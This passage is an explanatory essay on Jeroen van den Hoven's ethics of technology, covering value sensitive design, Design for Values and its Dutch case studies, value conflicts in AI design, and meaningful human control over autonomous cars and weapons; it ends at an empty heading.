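# Jeroen van den Hoven on value sensitive design and the ethics of AI

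## Who is Jeroen van den Hoven, and why does he want ethics done at the design stage?

Jeroen van den Hoven is a Dutch moral philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, especially computing. He is university professor at Delft University of Technology, where he holds the chair in Ethics and Technology and is scientific director of the Digital Ethics Centre. He is best known for arguing that designers should include moral values such as privacy and safety in the specification of a new system, alongside its speed and storage capacity, while the design can still change. He thinks laws and professional codes also matter but are not enough on their own, because they tend to come too late or be too weak.

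He started out in computer ethics, which was a small field in the 1990s. A few philosophers, including van den Hoven at Erasmus University Rotterdam, were writing about privacy in databases, ownership of software and blame for computer errors. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, names him as founding editor in chief of *Ethics and Information Technology*, a journal that began in 1999 and that he still edits. According to the World Health Organization's profile, *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*, he was the first scientific director of the 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology, a joint venture of the Dutch technical universities, from 2007 to 2013. He also founded the Dutch Research Council's programme on responsible innovation and chaired it until 2016. Responsible innovation is organised so that moral values and the people affected shape it from the start. He sits on the European Group on Ethics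 (EGE), which advises the European Commission, and he still publishes. TU Delft lists a 2026 article on justice in the green transition that he wrote with eleven others.

### Value sensitive design

Van den Hoven built on value sensitive design, a method for taking account of human values throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman, who works on human-computer interaction, and her colleagues began to develop it in the United States in the 1990s. It combines three kinds of investigation. Conceptual work covers who the technology will affect, which values are at stake for them, and what those values mean. Empirical work uses interviews, surveys and experiments to find out how people understand and rank those values. Technical work examines how a system's properties help or hinder a value, and then how to build a better system.

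Friedman's study of web browsers and cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor, combined all three. Her team first worked out what informed consent requires online. For instance, a site has to disclose what it does, and the user has to understand it and be free to refuse. They then checked the browsers of the late 1990s against these requirements and found that most users accepted cookies without knowing about them. Finally, they altered a browser to show users when cookies arrived, and tested it. What they learned at one stage led them to revise another.

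Van den Hoven (2017), in *Ethics for the Digital Age*, traces the underlying idea to Stanford computer science in the 1970s and credits Friedman as one of the first to formulate it. As a moral philosopher, he adds that somebody has to argue for the values that go into a design and answer for them to the people it affects, because a survey showing that users do not mind tracking doesn't establish that tracking them is acceptable. He also wants values such as justice or privacy broken down into "moral specs" that are as definite as any other engineering requirement. The Delft approach called Design for Values is a procedure for producing them.

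### The argument for front-loading

In *Values, Design and Information Technology*, van den Hoven called his position the "front loading of ethics". It starts from the observation that a finished technology reflects choices somebody made about things such as interfaces, default settings and access rules, and that these choices make some actions easy and others hard for everyone who comes later. His standard illustration comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 about the low bridges that the planner Robert Moses built over the parkways of Long Island. Cars could pass under them to reach Jones Beach, but the buses that poor and Black New Yorkers depended on could not.

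Joseph Pitt, an American philosopher of technology, objects that only people have values, because only people deliberate and act on them. He argues that the drawings of an overpass show its dimensions and loads, but no racism. Moses may have had racist aims, but for Pitt those aims belonged to him and not to the bridge. Pitt adds that a large project involves so many people with different aims that nobody could say whose values the structure is supposed to contain.

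Two of van den Hoven's Delft colleagues, Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, replied in 2014 by distinguishing the value designers intend, the value an artefact embodies and the value people realise when they use it. On their account, an artefact embodies a value if its designers gave it certain properties for the sake of that value and those properties tend to promote it when the artefact is used suitably. A Dutch sea dike embodies safety in this sense because engineers designed it to protect people from floods, and it does.

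This reply is a partial concession to Pitt, since the definition now includes the makers' intentions. It also makes the bridges a doubtful example, because historians dispute what Moses intended, as van den Hoven acknowledges in a footnote. If Moses did not want to keep anyone out, the bridges do not embody exclusion in van de Poel and Kroes's sense. Van den Hoven makes the broader claim that a technology can favour one idea of the good life over another whether or not anyone meant it to. The front-loading argument probably needs only this claim, since a low bridge stops buses whatever its designer intended, and a designer who could have foreseen this bears some responsibility. Pitt could accept all of this and keep his view about where values reside.

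A related worry, about moralism and relativism, is that people's values differ so much that an engineer or a philosopher may not be entitled to build any of them into a design. Van den Hoven answers that designers can't avoid doing so. A team that refuses to discuss values will still produce a design that favours some of them, as a result of habit or commercial pressure. This is a good reason to discuss values, but it doesn't settle whose should prevail when people disagree.

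The argument so far applies to bridges and lunch counters as well as to software, but van den Hoven thinks computing is special because it is a "constitutive technology", meaning that it partly makes up the activities in which people use it. In a hospital with electronic records, the fields on the screen determine much of what a nurse writes down, and the access rules determine who can read it. Replacing the system therefore partly replaces the practice of care. He concludes that a government's promises of patient-centred medicine or accountable administration are empty until someone builds them into the architectures, standards and protocols on which those services run.

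If designs favour some values over others, and digital designs reach this far into ordinary practices, then moral reflection has to take place while it can still alter the result. A change that early on requires editing only a line in a document later requires new hardware, new contracts and perhaps a new law.

### Two Dutch cases

Van den Hoven's favourite evidence comes from two expensive Dutch failures, one of which is the smart electricity meter. He says that the meter could take a reading every seven seconds, that privacy groups came to see it as a spying device, and that the upper house of parliament rejected the plan on data protection grounds.

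*Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2012) describes two government bills that would have put a smart meter in every Dutch household. The meters would have sent grid operators electricity readings every fifteen minutes and gas readings every hour, and operators could have cut off a customer's supply remotely. Anyone who refused a meter would have risked a fine of up to 17,000 euros or six months in prison. After the national data protection authority objected in June 2008, the minister of economic affairs required the customer's consent before energy suppliers could receive detailed readings, though they would still get daily readings without it. The lower house approved the bills that July.

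Dissatisfied, the Dutch consumers' association commissioned a legal test of the plan from the same two Tilburg scholars. In *Het wetsvoorstel 'slimme meters'*, Cuijpers and Koops (2008) examined the bills against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and the home. They concluded that the government had not shown that detailed readings, or making the meters compulsory, were necessary in a democratic society. Even daily figures can reveal whether anyone is at home. Senators took up the issue in the debate of 7 April 2009, recorded in the Eerste Kamer's *Energie-efficiëntie* (2009). The Socialist senator Reuten pointed out that the data protection authority had tested the plan only against the Dutch data protection act, and argued that the senate had its own duty to test it against the Convention.

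The chair suspended the matter and the senate did not vote the bills down, according to the Eerste Kamer's record for that afternoon. The minister had promised an amending bill that would drop the compulsion and the penalty, and had told the senators that for the moment they were voting on nothing. On 22 February 2011 the senate passed the original bills and their amendments together, without debate or a vote, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Hamerstukken* (2011). Householders could now keep their old meter, take a smart one but have the operator stop reading it, accept the standard reading every two months, or consent to more. But the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman argued in Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!* that remote reading should stay off until a customer asks for it.

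Van den Hoven concludes that the trouble would probably not have arisen if the engineers had taken privacy seriously from the start. The case supports him in part. Nobody had carried out a privacy assessment before the bills went to parliament, and less intrusive designs were available. A display inside the home could have shown people their consumption without any reading leaving the house. He also cites an encryption scheme, published by Flavio Garcia and Bart Jacobs in 2011, that lets a grid operator calculate a neighbourhood's total consumption without seeing any single household's figure. But the compulsion, backed by the threat of six months in prison, alarmed the senators most, and encryption would not have addressed that objection. The meters got through mostly because the rules around them changed.

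The national electronic patient record fared worse. The network was meant to let doctors and pharmacists anywhere in the country call up one another's files on a patient. By van den Hoven's account, it had taken ten years and an estimated 300 million euros when the senate turned it down over privacy and security. This time the senate did reject the law, voting unanimously against it on 5 April 2011, six weeks after passing the meter bills. Senators doubted that a system with so many users could be kept secure, and they disliked that patients would be included unless they objected. Health-care organisations then took over the network privately and ran it on the basis of prior consent. As with the meters, a rule about consent was a large part of the solution, but here the rule is also built into the software, which has to block a request when the patient has not agreed.

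He chose both examples after they had failed, so they are better evidence of the consequences of late objections than of whether early attention to ethics would have prevented the failures. A fairer test would also count projects that began with careful ethical work and failed anyway.

### When little is known

Van den Hoven himself raises a problem with starting early, usually called the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Designers can change almost anything about a technology when it is new, but they know little about its effects then, and by the time they learn what those effects are, they can change very little.

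The smart meter, which the Dutch government began planning in 2006, illustrates this. Its most striking danger is that fine-grained readings can reveal which film a household is watching, but the research that Cuijpers and Koops cite for this dates from 2011, so no one drawing up a specification in 2006 could have consulted it. They could, however, have worked out that a reading every fifteen minutes shows when a house is empty, which was reason enough to ask whether the readings needed to leave the house at all. The dilemma is worst for effects that nobody can imagine in advance, but many of the effects that make a project fail can be imagined.

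Van den Hoven's position allows for this. He asks innovators to obtain the relevant knowledge as far as they can, watch how a value works out in practice, and adjust. Eline de Jong, a philosopher at the University of Amsterdam, makes a similar point more sharply in her doctoral research. She argues that people should ask the ethical questions from the beginning but need not answer them all at once, as Engineers Online reported in *Ethische vragen over nieuwe technologie moeten met ontwikkeling meegroeien* (2026). Front-loading then becomes more a continuing commitment than a single inspection at the start, and it gives designers a reason to prefer systems that they can alter later.

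### From devices to institutions

If the rules around a meter matter as much as the meter, an ethics of design has to cover rules too. This is the theme of *Designing in Ethics* (2017), which van den Hoven edited with Seumas Miller, a philosopher of social institutions, and Thomas Pogge, a political philosopher known for his work on global poverty. Van den Hoven speaks of a "design turn" in applied ethics. In his account, moral philosophers early in the twentieth century mostly studied the meaning of words like "good" and "ought". From the 1960s many of them turned to practical questions such as war, abortion and civil rights. They usually applied a general theory to a case, and their verdicts often had little effect on what governments and professions did. The design turn moves attention to the institutions, infrastructure and technology that determine which options people have.

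Pogge's proposed Health Impact Fund is an example of this with no device involved. Drug companies earn most from patients who can pay, so diseases of the poor attract little research. Pogge would change the companies' incentives instead of condemning them. The fund would pay them according to how much a new medicine improves health, on condition that they sell it at cost.

Van den Hoven thinks about AI in the same way. In TU Delft's *Developing and maintaining values in a digital society* (2022), he said that the algorithm is a very small part of a socio-technical system, meaning the technology together with the people, rules and organisations through which it works. He added that whether the guards get decent pay matters just as much to the security of such a system.

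A later government can undo rules more easily than hardware. In 2011, Dutch senators secured the right to keep an old electricity meter, and that right lasted fifteen years. According to the Staatscourant (2025), the official gazette, every small connection must have a smart or digital meter from 1 January 2026, although householders can still have its communication function switched off.

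## How does Design for Values turn a moral value into something engineers can build?

The "moral specs" that Design for Values produces are design requirements, meaning properties that engineers can build into a system and test. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *Handbook of Ethics, Values and Technological Design* (2015), which van den Hoven edited with the Delft philosophers Pieter Vermaas and Ibo van de Poel, collects the early work. It has chapters on design methods, single values such as accountability or well-being, and fields of application such as architecture. In the accountability chapter, Joris Hulstijn and Brigitte Burgemeestre describe how accounting-software makers and the Dutch tax authority developed a certificate for reliable software, which they expected to make shops more accountable.

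Ten years later, Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven (2025) applied the approach to AI in *Ethics of AI*. They divide the work into identifying the relevant values, embedding them in the system, and assessing whether that succeeded once the system is in use. They want to close the gap between ethical principles and what developers do. AI guidelines mostly use the same words, such as transparency, fairness and privacy, but the people who write them understand those words very differently. Van den Hoven and his colleagues conclude that principles are not enough, citing Brent Mittelstadt's 2019 article *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*.

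### Why AI is harder

Buijsman and colleagues see two differences between AI and other technology. First, AI systems have more agency. Anti-lock brakes do one fixed thing in one situation, whereas a self-driving car takes its passenger across town without further instructions and starts events along the way that nobody specifically chose. Second, AI systems are more opaque. An engineer can explain why an engine failed, but the developers of a deep learning system can't explain why it classed a particular person as a fraudster. They also struggle to predict how it will respond to new inputs, because a small change in the input can have a large effect on the output. Buijsman and colleagues still don't consider AI a moral agent, so in their view responsibility stays with people.

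These differences disrupt the ordinary engineering routine of specifying a property, building it and checking it. The authors describe the alignment problem as the difficulty of verifying whether an AI system's behaviour accords with ethical values. Many AI researchers use the phrase more broadly, for the whole problem of getting a system to do what people intend. The narrower definition suits a design method, since engineers can do little with a requirement that nobody can check. The difficulty of checking also makes assessment in use more important for AI than for a sea dike.

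### From a value to a requirement

Design for Values first translates a value into norms, which state what respecting the value means in a particular setting, and then translates the norms into design requirements. Van de Poel calls this three-level structure a values hierarchy. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for human rights in AI*, illustrate it with privacy. In some settings, people may take privacy to involve informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erase one's data. Consent then becomes a requirement that the system process no data until the user opts in, and confidentiality becomes a requirement to use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Anyone can also read the hierarchy upwards to see what a requirement is for. The opt-in is there for the sake of consent, and consent for the sake of privacy.

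None of these steps is a logical deduction. Someone can care about privacy and still deny that a right to erasure makes sense in a land registry. Aizenberg and van den Hoven think the hierarchy is useful partly because it gives people who disagree a specific step to argue about.

What engineers have to build depends largely on which conception of the value the designers adopt. Van de Poel's *Design for values* (2024) applies three conceptions of privacy to a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as it can, store it anonymously where possible, and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need an interface for deciding who sees what, and a database has to record their decisions. If it means that information goes only where people find it fitting, so that a doctor sees a diagnosis but an employer doesn't, the designers have to settle the rules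 for sharing in advance and build them in. An app that holds hardly any data could satisfy the first conception and still give its users no say over that data.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, treat this choice as part of the design work. Conceptual engineering is the branch of philosophy that tries to assess and improve concepts as well as analyse them. They give the example of a social media platform for deliberative democracy, in which citizens reason together before deciding. It needs a completely different architecture from a platform for direct democracy or for "liquid" democracy, in which people can hand their vote to someone they trust. A team that agrees to "support democracy" therefore still has to decide which kind before it can design the platform.

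This step gives philosophers work to do on a design team. It is also where a company can most easily favor its own interests, since a firm that profits from data will prefer a conception of privacy that only requires users to click "I agree".

### A worked example

Another norm based on privacy is to limit the harm that data about people can cause them. Buijsman and colleagues mention k-anonymity as a requirement concrete enough to implement and verify. A data set is k-anonymous if everyone in it shares their identifying details with at least k − 1 others. Suppose a clinic wants to give researchers the records of six patients, and k must be at least 3. The clinic removes the names, replaces exact ages with ten-year bands, and keeps only the first two digits of each postcode. In this invented table, the researchers receive the last three columns.

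| Name (removed) | Exact age and postcode (removed) | Age band | Postcode area | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 34, 2611 | 30–39 | 26xx | HIV |
| Bram | 31, 2624 | 30–39 | 26xx | HIV |
| Carla | 38, 2613 | 30–39 | 26xx | HIV |
| David | 45, 2801 | 40–49 | 28xx | asthma |
| Emma | 42, 2806 | 40–49 | 28xx | diabetes |
| Farid | 49, 2803 | 40–49 | 28xx | migraine |

With exact ages and postcodes, all six patients differ, so k is 1 and anyone who knows Anna's age and postcode can find her row. After the changes, the patients form two groups of three, so k is 3 and the table meets the requirement.

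But suppose a colleague of Anna's sees the table. He knows her age, roughly where she lives, and that she is one of the six patients. He can't tell which of the first three rows is hers, but all three patients have HIV, so he learns that she has it. If he looked for Farid instead, he would be left with three possible diagnoses.

The clinic could also require every group to contain at least three different diagnoses, which would have stopped this release. But a group with three different cancers would pass, and the colleague would learn that Anna has cancer.

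A system can therefore pass the test and still violate the norm. Buijsman and colleagues warn that the initial specification of a value may be wrong, and that assessors who look only at the chosen measure can miss the harm. In the Handbook, Peter Kroes and van de Poel give a more general reason for caution. People can judge whether a measurement of a physical quantity such as temperature is good because they have networks of well-tested theories about such quantities. They have no comparable theories about moral values, so whether k should be 3 or 30 is itself a value judgement. Kroes and van de Poel don't conclude that such measurements are arbitrary, because technical codes and standards can help people reach a justified consensus on them.

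### When requirements conflict

A bank that uses AI to decide on loans wants to predict accurately who will repay, but must also treat men and women fairly and protect applicants' privacy. Buijsman and colleagues describe two conflicts between these aims. The bank can't use statistical fairness measures without data on applicants' gender, and collecting it reduces their privacy somewhat. Optimising a model for fairness can also make it much less accurate.

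They list four responses taken from van de Poel. Some invented figures show how these differ. The gap is the percentage-point difference between the approval rates for men and women.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 15 |
| B | 87% | 6 |
| C | 80% | 1 |

The bank can maximise, which means giving each model an overall score and choosing the model with the highest. If it subtracts the gap from the accuracy, B scores highest, with 81 points against 79 for C and 75 for A. If it multiplies accuracy by five before subtracting the gap, A beats B by 435 to 429. The result depends on how much weight accuracy gets relative to fairness, and somebody has to defend that weighting to the women who don't get loans.

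The bank can also satisfice, by setting a minimum for each value and accepting any model that meets them all. If accuracy must be at least 85% and the gap at most 10 points, only B qualifies. This needs no exchange rate, but the bank has to justify the thresholds, and different thresholds might let several models pass, or none.

Respecifying means replacing a requirement with another that serves the same norm without the conflict. For example, instead of requiring equal approval rates overall, the bank could interpret fairness as giving loans equally often to men and women who would repay. Model A might achieve this despite its gap. Similarly, the bank could let an outside auditor hold the gender data and use it only to test for bias. This protects privacy if privacy means sharing data appropriately, but not if it means keeping data secret. The danger is that a bank will choose a fairness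 measure because its favourite model passes it. Buijsman and colleagues note that optimising for the wrong measure can do vulnerable groups serious long-term harm.

Finally, the bank can innovate by looking for a design that meets all the original requirements. The paper's example is synthetic data, records of fake people with the same statistical patterns as real ones, which would let the bank test for bias without using real applicants' details. The paper cautions that the patterns have to match the bank's own customers, and that recent research has cast doubt on whether synthetic data fully protects privacy.

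Van de Poel argues in the Handbook that Arrow's impossibility theorem, best known from voting theory, also applies to value conflicts. It implies that no procedure can combine scores on separate values into one overall score without violating at least one minimally reasonable condition. Methods that maximise avoid this problem by assuming that the values share a common scale. Satisficing and innovation don't need that assumption, but they don't produce a single best design. He recommends combining several methods.

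### A duty to make both possible

Van den Hoven has a moral argument specifically for innovation. In *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012) start from an idea of the economist Timur Kuran. Each of a person's values rules out the feasible options that fall below some threshold, and if no option is left, the person is morally overloaded. Suppose the bank owes its depositors an accuracy of at least 88% and its applicants a gap of at most 5 points. None of the three models meets both requirements, so the bank will fail somebody whichever it picks. Even if its choice is justified, an obligation remains unmet, which philosophers call the moral residue.

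The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that people have a second-order duty to avoid such dilemmas. They ought to act so that whenever they ought to do each of two things, they can do both. In symbols this is O(OA & OB → M(A & B)), where O means "it ought to be that" and M means "it is feasible that". The duty holds even when people can't yet do both, because it requires them to bring about a situation in which they can.

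Kuran had listed ways of coping with overload, such as making up for a lapse later, avoiding the choice or revising one's values. Van den Hoven and his co-authors add another way, enlarging the set of feasible options. In their most everyday example, a parent feels obliged to go to the neighbours' house-warming party but also has to look after a baby. This was a dilemma in ancient Greece, but a baby monitor now lets the parent do both. Likewise, the bank would need a new model D, with, say, 89% accuracy and a gap of 4 points. Van den Hoven and his co-authors conclude that engineers have a responsibility to develop technology that lets people do what they ought to do.

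They admit that this can go wrong. Engineers may solve the technical part of a problem but leave the real problem unsolved. World hunger, for instance, arguably has more to do with the distribution of food, income and land than with production. New technology also creates new dilemmas. Nuclear power, for example, cuts emissions but leaves waste that will be dangerous for thousands of years. They count an innovation as moral progress only if it improves matters on every relevant value.

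This test is demanding, and one of their examples may fail it. They say smart security cameras, which restrict the flow of personal data, let a society have both security and privacy, but someone who minds being watched in the street gains little from rules about who sees the footage. The argument is more convincing as a reason to fund research than as a way to settle a present conflict, because until model D exists, the bank must still choose among A, B and C or lend without them.

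### Designing the organisation around the AI

The new option can be a different way of using an algorithm rather than a better algorithm. Buijsman and colleagues describe an insurance company in New Zealand that automated its claims processing. The company pays every claim the AI approves automatically and sends every possible rejection to a person for a full manual review. It accepts nearly 95% of claims almost instantly. Anyone whose claim it rejects gets a clear explanation and can identify who is accountable if the decision was a mistake.

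This works because the company loses some money if the AI wrongly approves a claim, but a customer could go without money they were owed if it wrongly rejects one. The company therefore doesn't let the AI reject anything. The design depends on fraudulent claims being fairly rare, and on the wrong payments costing little compared with the staff time saved. According to the paper, it would not carry over to a medical system that automatically told people they were ill and had a doctor check only the negative results. The 95% figure measures speed, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers decide the remaining claims well or tend to go along with the AI's suspicion.

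Uber's algorithm raised fares whenever demand rose, including during the Sydney hostage crisis of December 2014, when people were trying to get away. Only afterwards did the company add an organisational remedy, a control room where an operator could switch the algorithm off in an emergency. The operators were slow to react at first.

### Whose values count?

Designers can ask stakeholders what they value, including people who never use a system but are affected by it, such as a loan applicant's family. In 2011 Noëmi Manders-Huits, who also contributed to the Handbook, objected that value sensitive design has no normative basis. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020) lists two versions of this objection among the method's most prominent problems: designers follow what stakeholders value without asking whether stakeholders ought to value it, and they can't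 justify trading one value against another. Manders-Huits suggested adding a substantive ethical theory. According to *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (2022), Aimee van Wynsberghe did this for healthcare robots by building on care ethics, with attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness as the basic values.

Van den Hoven already accepts the premise of this objection when he discusses users who do not mind being tracked. Buijsman and colleagues want designers to consult stakeholders because stakeholders raise things designers would miss, but not to treat stakeholders' acceptance of a system as proof that it is morally acceptable. Van de Poel adds that a negotiated compromise may just reflect the wishes of whoever had the most power in the negotiation.

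The values need a justification from moral philosophy, but van de Poel doesn't want to tie the method to one theory when people disagree about which to accept. He hopes instead for what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on the requirements for different reasons. For example, a libertarian and a socialist could both insist that a bank let applicants appeal against a refusal. This seems a sensible way to run a project, though it gives designers no answer when people don't reach a consensus.

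For a firmer starting point, Aizenberg and van den Hoven put the four values behind the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (human dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity) at the top of the hierarchy and ask stakeholders to work out what these mean in a given setting. They treat human rights as moral values rather than existing law, so the resulting requirements can go beyond the law. They chose the Charter because it is the most widely shared set of such values among EU member states, but they acknowledge that human rights are controversial and that other cultures may choose differently.

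One of their examples is a university that wants software to plan students' courses. An algorithm can match courses to a student's grades and specialisation. A human adviser also helps students discover interests outside their comfort zone and supports them when they are anxious. Designers who study the whole activity can give the matching to the software and leave the guidance and support to the adviser.

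Starting from rights limits what stakeholders can agree to, which answers part of Manders-Huits's objection, but it doesn't rank the rights. In the bank's case, privacy and equal treatment both have a claim to protection, so the designers have to return to the four responses.

### Does the method work?

Van den Hoven and the founders of value sensitive design have treated this as an open question. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021), which van den Hoven co-authored, lists accounting for power first and evaluating the method second. Power matters in the bank example because the bank pays the designers and can ignore what they recommend, while the people it refuses may never hear that anyone was consulted. *Ethics and Values in Design* (2021) summarises two attempts by Manders-Huits and Michael Zimmer to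 work inside a technical team. They had trouble with competing values, the role of the person who speaks up for values, and justifying their choice of values.

Van de Poel wrote in 2024 that there seemed to be few good examples of people applying such methods to several values throughout a project and then systematically evaluating the result. He added that there were no good methods for checking whether a design embeds the values its makers intended.

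In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) reviewed 37 studies published up to 2024 that applied value sensitive design to AI. In 21 of them, the researchers did conceptual, empirical and technical work. Only one study reported repeating a stage, although repetition is central to the method. Researchers mostly relied on their own judgement to translate values into requirements, and seldom used a predefined procedure. Only one study mentioned generative AI. The review leaves out studies that modified the method, so it may miss some adaptations made for AI.

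Cociancig and Heuer examined how researchers work, not whether the resulting systems treat people better. To test that, someone would have to give comparable teams the same brief, have only some use the method, and observe the finished systems in use.

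## How can people stay responsible for what AI systems do?

Responsibility is one of the values that van den Hoven wants engineers to design for. In *AI and Ethics* (2023), a talk at the European Parliament, he listed the conditions under which people usually hold someone morally responsible. The person must have acted freely, known what they were doing, intended to do it, had the necessary mental and moral capacities, and controlled the outcome. Someone who didn't meet a condition may have an excuse, unless the failure was their own doing. A driver who was too drunk to brake in time can't plead incapacity, because he chose to drink.

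AI can undermine these conditions. A doctor may not know why a program recommends a treatment, and an operator may have only half a second to stop a machine. Van den Hoven compares responsible AI to a lazy chair, which suits people who feel lazy but isn't lazy itself. Responsible AI, likewise, is designed to help people who are trying to act responsibly. For example, a loan program that shows a bank employee why it suggests a refusal and lets her reverse it does this better than one that only gives her a score.

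On this view, the AI can't take over the responsibility. Buijsman and colleagues leave open whether AI systems can act or make decisions, but they deny that these systems are moral agents, citing a 2020 survey of attempts to build artificial moral agents. That survey is old for such a fast-moving field, but skill alone would not show that a system is a moral agent, since it could plan a route or write a program without understanding why anyone might blame it. Even someone who thinks a future system could be a moral agent has good reason not to let companies blame today's systems for the companies' own decisions.

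If the machine can't be responsible for a wrong someone has suffered, and no person meets the conditions for responsibility either, then nobody can properly answer for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004.

### From free will to machines

Van den Hoven's answer is meaningful human control. Campaigners and diplomats used the phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, and the EGE took it up in its 2018 statement. Many governments liked the phrase, but engineers didn't know what it required of them. Van den Hoven told Jurjen Slump, in *Ethics for robotics requires a tailor-made approach*, that nobody can build a system to meet the requirement until someone has worked out what it means in concrete cases.

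In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to define meaningful human control. Van den Hoven first had the idea, and Filippo Santoni de Sio, then also a philosopher at Delft, developed it and led the writing. They start from a theory of free will that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998, which holds that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, so long as they have "guidance control" over them.

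A person has guidance control only if the process that produces their decision responds to reasons. An agoraphobic man may see that he ought to go outside to help an injured neighbour but be unable to, because his phobia doesn't respond to that reason. The process must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin does own the process, so they are still responsible for the result.

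Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. This lets them apply Fischer and Ravizza's questions about the mind to a car or a weapon together with the people around it.

### Tracking and tracing

The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of people and to the relevant facts. Van den Hoven took the term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For a fact P, such as "there are children near the target", tracking means two things:

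- If P were true, the system would register P.
- If P were false, the system would not register P.

If a system tracks the moral reasons of the relevant people, it would behave differently if those reasons were different. A good record isn't enough to show this, because the condition covers situations that have not occurred. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

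The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both the system's capabilities and possible effects and the fact that others may legitimately hold this person responsible for those effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision, such as a drunk driver's decision to drink, or to another person, such as an engineer who left a pilot with an aircraft he couldn't control.

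Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say that meeting both is enough.

### A car with a supervising driver

Imagine a car that steers, brakes and keeps its distance on the motorway. The manufacturer tells the driver to keep a hand on the wheel, watch the road and take over when necessary. Suppose the system misidentifies a large white truck as sky. A driver died in 2016 when a car in autonomous mode made this error.

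The software has failed to track a fact that matters, since it would have driven on whether or not a truck was there. But tracking applies to the car and driver together, so an alert driver could make up for the software by braking. After an uneventful hour, though, the driver's attention has probably drifted. At 120 kilometres an hour the car covers 33 metres a second. If she needs three seconds to look up, understand and brake, the car travels 100 metres before it starts to slow, even though her hand is on the wheel.

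Tracing may fail as well. The driver knows that people will blame her for a crash, but after months of smooth trips she believes the car can see trucks. The engineers know it sometimes can't, but they assume that handling this is the driver's job and that a crash would be her fault. Nobody both understands the car's limits and accepts responsibility for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have the manufacturer find out whether real drivers are able and motivated to do their part, and then change the training, the licence or the division of tasks.

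Control in this sense doesn't depend on how close anyone is to the steering. For example, a slow driverless shuttle might run in a lane closed to pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. It can't cope with cyclists, but the closed lane keeps them away. It follows the traffic authority's rules, and a passenger in a hurry can't make it speed. If an engineer at the operating company knows what the shuttle can't do, has the power to halt it, and accepts that she would have to answer for a collision, the shuttle could meet both conditions without a human operator.

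### A weapon that selects its targets

A weapon that chooses and attacks targets after launch would have to track the reasons behind the laws of war. Those laws permit an attack only if it has a legitimate target, is militarily necessary, and does not harm civilians disproportionately. The weapon would also have to distinguish civilians who appear to have joined the fighting from other civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded in 2018 that robots could not do this on a modern battlefield, so an army that let them start attacks there unsupervised would not have meaningful human control.

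Tracing puts heavy demands on the commander. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, whether civilians may be nearby, whether staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could take over its software. A general who signs the order without understanding these things does not meet the tracing condition, even if military law makes her responsible.

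Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro, think that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar M. Roorda argues instead that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the human decision can come earlier, but doubt that existing procedures give commanders the understanding they need. They leave open whether people could have enough control over a future autonomous weapon.

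They also accept the uncomfortable consequence that a commander who knows a weapon can't spare civilians, and uses it for that reason or in spite of it, has meaningful human control. She is also guilty of an unlawful attack. The account therefore identifies who can answer for an attack, but other principles are needed to judge whether the attack was right. It also doesn't answer the objection, which the Holy See shares, that letting a machine decide over life and death is wrong in itself, however well the machine works.

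### Whose reasons?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the reasons must be human and relevant in the circumstances. They admit that people who disagree about norms will also disagree about whether a system is under control. With a car, the driver may want to get home quickly, a cyclist wants room, and the legislature wants everyone to keep to the speed limit. The driver's own reasons can also conflict. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later distinguished reasons close to an action, such as the intention to brake now, from more distant ones, such as the plan to arrive home safely. A car could get each manoeuvre right and still fail to get the driver home safely.

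Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (2026) that patients' reasons count alongside clinicians'. A hospital can't make a system respond to patients' reasons if its staff don't take seriously what patients tell them.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system should track the reasons people ought to act on, regardless of what motivates them. This excludes a driver's impatience but, as Veluwenkamp points out, creates another difficulty. The reason not to run over a cyclist may apply equally to the driver, the engineer and a passer-by. If so, the car's tracking of that reason doesn't show which of them is responsible.

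Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that many reasons come with a role. A professor has reasons to make time for her students because she is their supervisor, even if supervision is good for everyone. They concede that the account then covers only cases where somebody has such a role. The difficulty seems more serious for a version that tries to derive responsibility from tracking alone than for the original account, which has the tracing condition to identify a responsible person.

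### Is control the same as responsibility?

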